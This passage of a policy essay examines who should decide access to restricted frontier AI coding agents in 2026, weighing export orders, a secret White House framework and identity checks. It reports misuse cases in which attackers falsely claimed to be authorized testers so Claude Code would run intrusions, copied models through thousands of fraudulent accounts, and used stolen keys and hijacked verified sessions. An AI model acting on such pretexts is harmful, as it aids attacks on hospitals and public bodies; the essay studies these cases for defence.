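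Both grounds fit the order imperfectly. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the order covered foreign persons from everywhere. The statute requires an interagency and public-notice process for the emerging-technology power, and four members of Congress asked in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) whether the department had followed it. Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and maintained that none was necessary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) says that "is informed" letters usually concern specific trading partners and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

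The government still had an arguable case. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave some factual support to the concern about foreign intelligence services. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) cautions that courts give the government considerable leeway on national security. The reading based on output is also partly persuasive. A US company that emails controlled attack technology to a buyer in Brazil is exporting it, and it is hard to see why the same information should escape control because a model wrote it. But this reading supports filtering certain answers better than it supports banning every use. It would also need something like the exemption for vulnerability disclosure, or a foreign programmer could need a licence to receive a report on a flaw in their own software.

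Legion LegalTech, a US software company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argued, among other things, that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. The department lifted the controls a week later.

The November 2026 rule on data centres leaves the earlier view of remote access partly intact, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). So a provider of a hosted model still cannot rule out that serving a foreign customer is an export.

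### Would stronger KYC have allowed a narrower order?

Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for some Americans if it had had better customer records. On 12 June it had mostly email addresses, payment details and internet addresses, and as R Street points out, a user can disguise their location with a virtual private network. BIS's customer guidance applies to exporters generally, which R Street overlooks when it argues that KYC is a banking requirement with no legal application to an AI company. However, the guidance does not require exporters to collect a passport from everyone who uses a product.

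Ordinary identity checks would have been of limited help. A US driver's licence does not prove citizenship. A foreign passport does not show whether its holder is a permanent US resident, and the order's terms would normally have allowed permanent residents. Where one employee verifies a whole workspace, the provider does not learn the nationalities of the others. An American could also pass the model's answers to a foreign colleague, which a login check would not reveal.

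The Mythos 5 case shows the limits of KYC more clearly. Anthropic had selected its users organization by organization and knew who they were, but had to shut the model off anyway. The order barred the partners' foreign employees and also the Anthropic staff who helped maintain the models. Given time, partners could have supplied lists of their US staff, but ninety minutes would hardly have been enough. Even with those lists, Anthropic would have had to run the service without some of the people who knew it best.

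After the order, Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. Such controls are feasible for a small tier such as Anthropic's Red Team Access, where each approved user could prove their status once. Checking hundreds of millions of ordinary users would mean collecting their immigration documents. The threat has little to do with immigration, because an American criminal could have used the reported technique as easily as a foreign one.

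Two narrower orders would not have required this screening. The department could have required Anthropic to block the behaviour in Amazon's report for everyone, which is roughly what the new classifier did. It could also have limited Mythos 5 to organizations it trusted, regardless of their staff's nationality, as it did two weeks later.

Stronger KYC would have been more useful if the order had targeted the countries in the military-intelligence rule. Anthropic already refused to serve companies in China or under majority Chinese ownership, so the government could have demanded better proof of location and ownership from customers who looked doubtful. Exporters already do similar screening, and it would not have affected most users.

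Approval by organization has its own drawback, because it excludes everyone at a firm that isn't listed. If one of the four people in the hospital tester's firm were Canadian, the 12 June order would have barred that person but, in theory, not the other three. Under the 26 June letter, all four could have used Mythos 5, but only if the US government had put their firm on the list.

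## Who should decide which customers are trusted?

In the summer of 2026, the power to choose customers for the strongest coding agents began to move from Anthropic and OpenAI to the US government. An independent body could also decide, but this has only been proposed. Whoever decides, a security firm that wants access needs to know the criteria beforehand, how long a decision takes and whether it can appeal. It also has reason to care whether the decider gains from refusing it and who can hold the decider to account.

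### The companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have the best view of what their customers do, and they can close an account in moments. A government office or an accrediting body would first have to ask the companies for the records.

This is a strong reason to leave monitoring and revocation to the companies, but a weaker one to let them decide on admission. New applicants have no record of use, and another body could check their accreditations and registry entries just as well.

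Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* argued that they now also compete on access to AI models, and that Anthropic and OpenAI help decide who gets it. Organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A firm without such a model may find fewer flaws than a rival that has one, and may lose clients even if its staff are better. In June it was too early to tell whether this was happening.

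Both companies also have a financial interest in which customers they trust. Anthropic sells a code scanner and OpenAI supplies security vendors, so an applicant may be competing with the company that judges it or with that company's partners. But the revenue from a large customer could tempt either company to admit it on weak evidence. Axios gives no example of either kind of favouritism.

A firm that Anthropic turns away can still try OpenAI. That competition protects applicants, but it also means that a company with strict checks may lose customers to the other. A refused firm has few other options. It can reapply to Anthropic, but Anthropic judges that application too. A court would hear a complaint only on narrow grounds, such as discrimination or antitrust law, because a private company may generally choose its customers.

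### The June executive order

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for AI developers. It has three parts:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The director consults other officials and relies on classified tests of the models' cyber abilities.
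2. A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before release to the partners, so the public may wait longer. The order does not define a trusted partner or set out a procedure for becoming one. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so an organization left off the list cannot use the order to challenge its exclusion.

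Some officials had earlier likened the planned oversight to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The order's final text rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers kept control over release dates and the government gained no veto, but it expected some of the terms to appear in procurement standards and contracts. Another law firm, Ropes & Gray, warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review period and the partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

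The government has information that the companies lack. Its intelligence agencies may know that a respectable-looking firm works for a foreign intelligence service, which no business registry would show. Officials can also favour organizations that matter more to the public than to an AI company's revenue. The order requires them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

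The NSA's role is more awkward because it protects US government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, so it sometimes benefits when a flaw stays unpatched. Its intelligence would also rarely help with an ordinary case such as the hospital tester's, where the open question is whether the client consented.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June, but at the government's request it started with roughly 20 customers, whom it did not name. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), OpenAI said only customers approved by the Trump administration could use the new model, Sol.

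The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's milder launch notice, which described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". If the government only received the list, OpenAI was still choosing its own customers, but officials had a veto if they could remove names.

OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default". It called the preview a temporary step towards a wider release within weeks. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

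The administration then seemed to want a permanent role. CNBC's report *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said future rollouts would need explicit government approval of the partners involved. According to another account, Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the administration had launched that week, would approve the partners. The June order had planned a clearinghouse with the narrower task of coordinating the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

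A White House official told CNBC that the administration does not approve releases and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". Later events did not fully match either account. By October, Anthropic was admitting most security customers itself and reviewing only Specialized Access jointly with the government. Government approval may therefore matter most for new models in the weeks before general release.

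### The unpublished framework

Officials went over the finished framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and a few others at the White House on 4 August. The officials had no plans to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and uninvited companies did not learn what was in it.

Axios' *Scoop* reported, based on leaked details, that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define either term. During the government's review, the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Various officials would carry out the review, with no single agency in charge, so a firm that wanted to ask why it was not a trusted partner would have no obvious office to contact.

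By September, membership was "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but companies were confused about how to get it. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework to be published, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argued that secrecy helped the large companies that had seen the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs worried customers might come to prefer models that look "government-approved". The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

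The good reasons for classifying the tests don't apply to the criteria for trusted partners. A developer could train a model to score low on a published test, and a foreign government could learn from it which abilities worry the NSA most. Anthropic publishes its own criteria for trusted partners, and an intruder who reads them still has to obtain the accreditation they require.

### Is it a licensing system?

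The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. It thinks the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though it accepts that no single step created one. Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration used export controls against Anthropic's two strongest models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. The think tank doubts that this consent was free, because OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that refused a request.

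Other critics reached similar conclusions. Nolan reported that Adam Thierer of R Street, which generally favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill on AI oversight, objected that political appointees were deciding "company by company" who could use the newest model.

The administration's defence relies on the order's text and on the fact that developers sign up by choice. The text is clear, but the dispute is about what happens to a developer that declines. The only public case is Anthropic's alleged refusal to fix or withdraw Fable 5. That case was not about joining the framework, so it does not prove that the framework is compulsory. Still, a cautious company would probably treat the next request as an instruction.

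The arrangement is in some ways worse for customers than an openly declared licensing system. A licensing statute would normally set out criteria, a deadline and a way to challenge decisions in court. A firm that wanted GPT-5.6 in late June had none of these, and if it was left out, it could not tell whether OpenAI or the government had decided.

The Center for American Progress also warns of favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, officials secretly give one party's national committee early access before an election and refuse the other's, or hold back a model that competes with a company in which the president's family has invested. The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but because the list of partners is secret, outsiders could not detect favouritism if it occurred.

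### An independent body

Anthropic has suggested that an independent third party could host work like Project Glasswing. The more concrete proposals are for bodies that would check models and developers, but parts of those proposals would also suit vetting customers.

The most developed proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July. The Commerce Department would license independent verification organizations, and each of the largest developers would have to hire one to assess how it handles catastrophic risk, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, defends private verifiers on the grounds that nobody yet knows how to test a model well enough to call it safe. It argues that small specialist groups do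 the strongest independent work and that testing methods will need rebuilding as models improve.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) explains that evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. AI companies could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition stops a company from buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the July version of the FRONTIER Act addresses this by having the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the AI companies.

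A body that vetted customers could start from the accreditation that penetration testers already have. The hospital's tester would submit her registration, certificates and references once, and both AI companies would accept the credential the body issued. The hospital could also confirm directly to the body which systems it had agreed to have tested and on which dates, which neither AI company asks it to do now. The companies would keep monitoring her account and could still close it.

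When companies share a credential, one mistake also affects all of them. If the body wrongly refused the tester, she would lose access to both models, and an intruder who deceived the body would gain access to both. The body would therefore need a separate appeals panel, and each company would still need the freedom to refuse someone the body had approved.

Staffing could be a bottleneck too. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, raised this problem in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) about a plan for mandatory government tests of new models. A developer could release its model if the testers missed their deadline, so the requirement would hold only if the testing agency had the capacity to finish on time. A customer-vetting body with too few reviewers would face an even harder choice when a deadline passed, between admitting people it had not checked and keeping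 honest defenders waiting.

The table compares the three deciders. The entries for an independent body describe what it could offer, because no such body yet vets customers for these models.

| | Company | US government | Independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Detailed at Anthropic, vague at OpenAI | None for trusted partners | Possible, as with existing accreditations |
| Appeal | A new application to the same company | None in the June order | A separate panel, if the founders create one |
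| Speed | Targets of two days to two weeks at Anthropic, none at OpenAI | No known deadline for choosing partners | Slow to set up; one check could then serve several companies |
| Conflict of interest | May compete with applicants; earns money from those it admits | Political favour; the NSA's own use of flaws | Depends on fees from applicants or AI companies |
| Accountability | To owners and customers | To Congress, courts and voters, but secrecy weakens all three | Depends on its charter and outside audits |

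On this comparison, the work is best split among the companies, the government and an independent body. The companies are best placed to watch accounts and close them. The government is best placed to warn about foreign services and set rules that courts can review. An independent body would be the best judge of a tester's credentials and her client's consent, but it would take time to build, and defenders need decisions now. Until then, the companies could address much of the objection to their role by publishing their criteria, giving reasons for refusals and letting someone outside the sales and product teams hear appeals.

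### Defenders outside the United States

Foreign governments and companies depend on these decisions but have no vote in the elections that might change them. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that when Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy. After the August framework, Axios reported that it was still unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

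Few of them can build a substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year, and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power for such models. They recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, keep open-weight models as a hedge, pool resources with their neighbours and continue investing in basic security. They add that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems, so losing access to a frontier model would not leave a well-run hospital defenceless today. Dependence on these models will matter more as they improve.

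The United States could offer a modest guarantee, such as promising an ally several weeks' notice before cutting off access, or exempting a named list of hospitals, grid operators and security agencies from any sudden order. Americans would also benefit, because US hospitals run software that people in other countries maintain. If an order shuts those maintainers out, flaws in their software stay unfixed in the United States too.

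Neither the companies nor an independent body could give such a guarantee on their own, because a US order can override their approvals, as one did with Mythos 5. An international body with allied governments on its board would face the same limit as long as US companies own the models.

### The bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills to regulate frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

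| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main rule on release |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Trahan) | Independent verification organizations | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organizations | Approval before any release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft (Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and power to block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous |

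None of the measures in this comparison sets rules for choosing customers. The bills cover whether a company may release a model, but the company could still decide who gets its less restricted versions. The MONITOR Act is the most relevant to the present dispute because it would turn the administration's informal approvals into an open licensing system. That would give developers a legal process, but a security firm left out of an early release would not directly benefit.

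Regulation and liability might also affect customers indirectly. A regulator that can block a model can also negotiate a partial release, as the Commerce Department did when it let a list of organizations use Mythos 5 again. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A developer facing such claims might demand better security from customers who run agents on live networks, or stop serving small firms that cannot afford insurance.

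The SAFE AI Act sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), promises "due process" and new duties for frontier labs, but it mentions no rights for the labs' customers. Most of the Act would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those parts would not apply until the middle of 2028, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Such an order could again cut off hospitals and security firms with little warning. Congress could reduce that risk by requiring the government to publish its criteria for exempting customers, answer applications by a deadline, and give refused applicants written reasons that they can challenge in court.

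## Do identity checks stop determined abusers?

Identity checks can stop a careless abuser, and they make it much more expensive to run thousands of accounts. They do far less against someone who needs only one account and is willing to steal, borrow or buy it. Some intruders described in Anthropic's threat reports worked for weeks under the names of honest customers whose keys they had stolen. Researchers have measured the effectiveness of KYC more carefully in finance, and those results are not encouraging either.

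### Five kinds of abuser

If someone wants to use a coding agent to attack a hospital's network, which checks hinder them depends on what they already have.

| Abuser | Checks that raise the cost | Checks that do little |
|---|---|---|
| Curious amateur | ID document and selfie; having to explain the work | Small payments |
| Criminal for profit | One account per person; proof of a testing record; monitoring | Payment thresholds; signed promises |
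| State-backed team | Ownership checks; warnings from intelligence agencies; monitoring | Passports and company registrations, which a government can issue itself |
| Insider | Approved devices; a separate log for each user; background checks | Checks on the organization, which is genuine |
| Account thief | Short-lived keys; limits on where a key works; alerts when behaviour changes | Every check at sign-up, because the real owner passed them |

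Amateurs have little to gain from an attack and may well give up when the provider asks for a passport. Criminals compare the price of a false identity with the likely ransom. Insiders and thieves use real identities that the provider has already accepted.

Evidence of a security career separates abusers from legitimate researchers less well than it seems to. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha, that targeted about fifty organizations and used Claude to look for flaws in security products. Two members were undergraduates. One of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive security role at another, so that student could have shown a provider relevant experience on a truthful CV. In a separate case, an extortionist claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for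 reporting flaws to two of the victim companies. A record of reported flaws is one of the criteria for admission to a trusted-access program.

### Extortion and espionage with Claude Code

In summer 2025, a single criminal used Claude Code to steal data for extortion from perhaps 17 or more organizations within a month. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), the targets included healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. In a file of standing instructions for the agent, the criminal claimed to be an authorized security tester with support contracts. The agent scanned thousands of remote-access systems for a way in, collected passwords and copied records. It then analyzed the victims' financial data to work out how much to demand, and the ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic banned the accounts, began building a classifier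 for this kind of activity and passed technical details to its partners.

That September, Anthropic detected a larger operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports a handful of confirmed break-ins among roughly 30 targets, which included technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators posed as staff of legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Claude Code did 80 to 90% of the work. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from scouting a network to attacking it. They also had to check the agent's results because it sometimes reported passwords that did not work.

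The attack lasted long enough to trigger Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

Both groups of operators told the agent they were doing authorized security work, and nobody asked for proof, as a trusted-access program would have. But Anthropic did not disclose how either group had registered its accounts, and both campaigns took place before it began asking some consumers for ID in April 2026. The two cases therefore do not establish whether a passport check would have worked.

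Identity checks would probably be a small obstacle to determined abusers. A single $500,000 ransom would pay for many false papers, and a state can supply genuine ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes North Korean operatives who used Claude to invent professional identities and win remote jobs at Fortune 500 technology companies. They passed technical tests and interviews, which is more screening than an AI company does for most customers.

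Phone verification, a weaker check, failed in 2026. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but operators at three Iranian propaganda bodies registered and verified accounts with foreign phone numbers. They then told the model their employers and job titles, which helped Anthropic identify them.

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, looked for patterns in 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Four in five of the accounts had misused Claude Code. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though better detection may explain some of the rise.

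An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect match). The most dangerous accounts stood out for what they asked the model to do, especially once inside a victim's network. This favours monitoring over checks at sign-up, because a provider sees those requests only after it has given the customer access. Guru and colleagues chose accounts that Anthropic had caught and could describe in detail, so their figures don't cover abusers it missed and can't be used to tell whether verified accounts behave better than others.

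### Working under someone else's name

In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist (a hacker with a political cause) attacked European political parties, media outlets and think tanks for a month using only stolen API keys. Honest customers had left the keys exposed in public software packages. The hacktivist switched between keys to blend the attack traffic with the owners' own, and broke into at least 14 of the 42 targets.

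Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for data theft, also stole an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Anthropic points out that a stolen key is worth money, lets the thief work at the owner's expense, and makes the owner look responsible. All the keys came from customers' systems, not from Anthropic's.

The seven-day limit on keys in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program would have cut those three weeks to one. But some thieves would steal the next key too. One group offered cheap access to Claude, gave its customers a different model, and installed software that stole their Anthropic credentials. A similar scheme kept stealing credentials from the same computer after the victim replaced them. Tying a key to approved network addresses, as OpenAI does for GPT-6 Cyber, is safer because the key doesn't work elsewhere. But a thief who controls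 a computer on the approved network can still use it.

Abusers can get past identity checks by taking over sessions that other people have verified. A Russian-speaking criminal lured people to copies of verification websites that relayed everything to the real sites. The victims completed genuine checks, and the criminal then took over their verified sessions.

The same criminal also wanted a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. After stealing keys from one AI vendor, the criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, all of which failed. This is one case, and Anthropic doesn't describe which defences stopped the attempts, but it shows that a company can keep a determined criminal from reaching a restricted model.

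### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

Some abusers want to copy the model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar complaint to a House of Representatives committee, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its restrictions.

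The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A busy programmer's agent could easily produce that many, so a volume cap on each account would have caught little of the copying. The companies bought access from resellers that ran large networks of accounts. One reseller had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it.

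Anthropic found the fraudulent accounts through shared payment methods, timing and near-identical prompts, and it traced some of them to individual researchers without needing identity documents. It then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups. Fraudulent accounts had used these routes most, so special access for researchers evidently attracts impostors too.

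The copying grew anyway. Anthropic reported in September that it had since disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs. The largest, which it attributed to Alibaba, made over 151 million exchanges between May and July, more than nine times February's total for all three companies. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to one organization and act against them together. When it detects signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can demand ID, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

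Identity checks should be most useful against abuse that requires many accounts. If a usable verified identity costs $100 on the black market, that is a trivial expense for an intruder who needs one account, but a reseller has to pay $500,000 to replace 5,000 accounts, and pay again after the next ban. A company of Alibaba's size could afford that, but finding 5,000 people takes longer than creating 5,000 email addresses. Resellers can avoid part of the cost by using stolen keys, which are already tied to someone's identity.

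Another of the seven labs, Zhipu, gave up for a different reason. It tried to copy Fable's cyber abilities, but the model's safeguards made the answers less useful. Its staff switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and a rival US company's model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. Zhipu had no trouble getting accounts, having rotated through 273 of them in ten days for another campaign.

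### Outsiders with Mythos Preview

Outsiders were using Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it to its chosen partners. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* describes a small group that communicated through a private Discord channel. eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* describes the group as a handful of people.

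One member of the group that gained access to Mythos Preview was an Anthropic contractor or worked for one. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group combined this person's access with information from an earlier leak to guess where the model was. The group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and reportedly still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

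Vetting the approved organizations made no difference, because this group never applied. The group did no reported harm only because its members didn't want to. A few curious people, including a contractor, reached a restricted model immediately, although a criminal who attacked thirty companies could not reach an unreleased one. Anthropic's later conditions for its higher tiers, such as background checks and approved devices, address this kind of risk among customers. Contractors need the same controls, but a customer access program doesn't provide those controls for contractors.

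Anthropic's September report found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos models. That is encouraging, but few people had access to them. Anthropic also found none on Fable, which anyone could buy, so the safeguards may have contributed as much as the vetting.

### What happened when researchers posed as criminals

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested KYC in finance by posing as the customers it should catch. They asked for shell companies, which do no real business but can own property and hold bank accounts. A shell company is an effective way to hide criminal money if nobody can trace its owner. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international rules against money laundering, requires countries to ensure that authorities can find the owner. In practice, this depends on whether the firms that set up companies ask customers for identity documents.

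The researchers invented 21 consultants and sent 7,466 email enquiries to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. In each email, the consultant asked for a confidential company and a list of the documents required. The researchers assigned versions of the email at random, so that differences in the replies would reflect the emails and not the firms. In the baseline version, the consultant came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway. In the second, the consultant came from a country with a reputation for corruption and worked in government procurement. In the third, the consultant came from a country associated with terrorism and worked with Muslim charities. In the fourth, the consultant offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

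Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for none at all. The table gives results for the international sample as shares of all emails sent. The last column shows how many firms a customer would have to approach, on average, to get an offer of an untraceable company.

| Version | No reply | Certified ID required | No ID required | Approaches needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
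| Baseline | 44.9% | 18.9% | 8.7% | 12 |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 15.2% | 8.9% | 11 |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 15.3% | 5.4% | 18 |
| Offer to pay extra | 49.9% | 14.2% | 6.0% | 17 |

An obvious corruption risk hardly changed a customer's chances of getting an untraceable company. A hint of terrorism lowered them, but sending the 18 emails needed in that case is not much work. Findley and colleagues stress that fewer firms demanded certified documents when the customer offered extra money. But fewer firms waived documents altogether, so the offer didn't make an untraceable company easier to get.

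Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the US and Britain, which most people did not expect. In a separate US sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no identity documents. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect compliance, which suggests that identity checks can work when someone enforces them.

It is less clear whether reminders help. The original paper found that telling firms about the rules made no difference overall. But in a journal article on the international experiment, Allred, Findley and colleagues found that firms in tax havens did respond to mentions of international law.

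The researchers repeated the exercise in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their laws. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that firms offered a company without ID in response to 10% of emails, up from 8.7%, and demanded certified ID in response to 5.6%, down from 9.7%. The two rounds used different pools of firms, so the apparent decline in compliance may not be real, but there is no sign of improvement. The FATF's president complained in 2021 that most banks and supervisors took a "tick-box approach". Banks do somewhat better on risk. *Banking Bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2025) found that they respond to signs of risk in a customer's country, though the effects are small.

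These experiments measure whether firms carry out the check, not whether a completed check stops a criminal. A launderer also needs only one lax firm among thousands, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are just two firms that run their own checks. Failures to apply the rules are therefore more likely among intermediaries such as resellers, cloud platforms and contractors. The copying of Claude and the access to Mythos Preview both went through such intermediaries.

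### How much criminal money do the rules catch?

By the usual estimates, anti-money-laundering rules have very little effect on criminal finances. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020) puts the effect at less than 0.1%. According to Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), which quotes the sums behind this figure, authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion a year, while banks and other businesses spend more than $300 billion on compliance. Other estimates are higher but still small. interest.co.nz reports that the United Nations estimated 0.2% worldwide in 2011, and Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated 1.1% for Europe in 2016.

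All of these figures divide a known sum by a guess at total criminal proceeds, because criminals don't report their income. They also count only the money that authorities seize, which is why *Uncomfortable truths?* treats the share seized as a temporary proxy for effectiveness. Suppose the rules discouraged half of all profitable crime, so that criminals made $3 trillion instead of $6 trillion. If authorities seized $3 billion, their success rate would still be only 0.1%, and the rules would look useless. Comparing compliance costs with the sums recovered has the same flaw, because it ignores the crimes that the rules prevented.

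However, there is little evidence of deterrence on that scale. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, accept that the system's effect is hard to measure but still consider the system expensive and "far from effective". The low figures are good evidence that KYC rarely lets the authorities take the money, but weak evidence of how much crime it prevents.

AI companies face the same problem. Anthropic, for example, knows how many accounts it has banned but not how many abusers it has missed, so nobody can calculate its success rate.

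### What a verified name is still good for

A check that a determined abuser can pass may still be worth having, for four reasons.

Identity checks can deter abuse because someone who has handed over a passport has more to lose. This deterrent should be strongest for amateurs and for honest professionals tempted to go beyond a contract, and weakest for state-backed teams that US courts can't reach.

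**Linking accounts.** Anthropic has linked accounts through payments and timing, but abusers can change those more easily than a face.

One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news with Claude, and Anthropic expected the people behind the operation to try again after the ban. They would need another person's identity each time they returned if Claude required identity verification.

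**Investigation.** A real name gives the police somewhere to start, unless the abuser stole the account.

Anthropic's threat reports do not test any of these benefits. They do not compare misuse by verified and unverified customers, count the abusers who gave up when asked for ID, measure how many banned customers came back under another name, or show whether identity records led to arrests. The finance experiments cannot settle these questions either, because they tested a different industry and stopped before any crime took place.

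Two studies could settle some of the open questions. A provider could require ID from a random half of new accounts and compare how much abuse it later found in each half, though this would not show whether the abusers it turned away went to a competitor or an open-weight model. Outside researchers could also adapt Findley, Nielson and Sharman's method by applying to trusted-access programs as fictitious penetration testers, with the companies' consent, and counting how many get in.

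## What do access gates cost legitimate users?

Safeguards against intruders also block some legitimate security work. Trusted-access programs can restore access for that work, but only to people who qualify, submit identity documents and, usually, accept that the provider will keep a record of their prompts. Anyone who fails the checks, or needs help before the review ends, has to do the blocked work without the agent.

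### How much honest work do safeguards block?

*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 430 vulnerable programs. For each program, separate requests asked the model to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept and write a working exploit. Security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a usable attack. The study counted all 430 explanations as safe, and 157 proofs of concept that would give an attacker little or no control.

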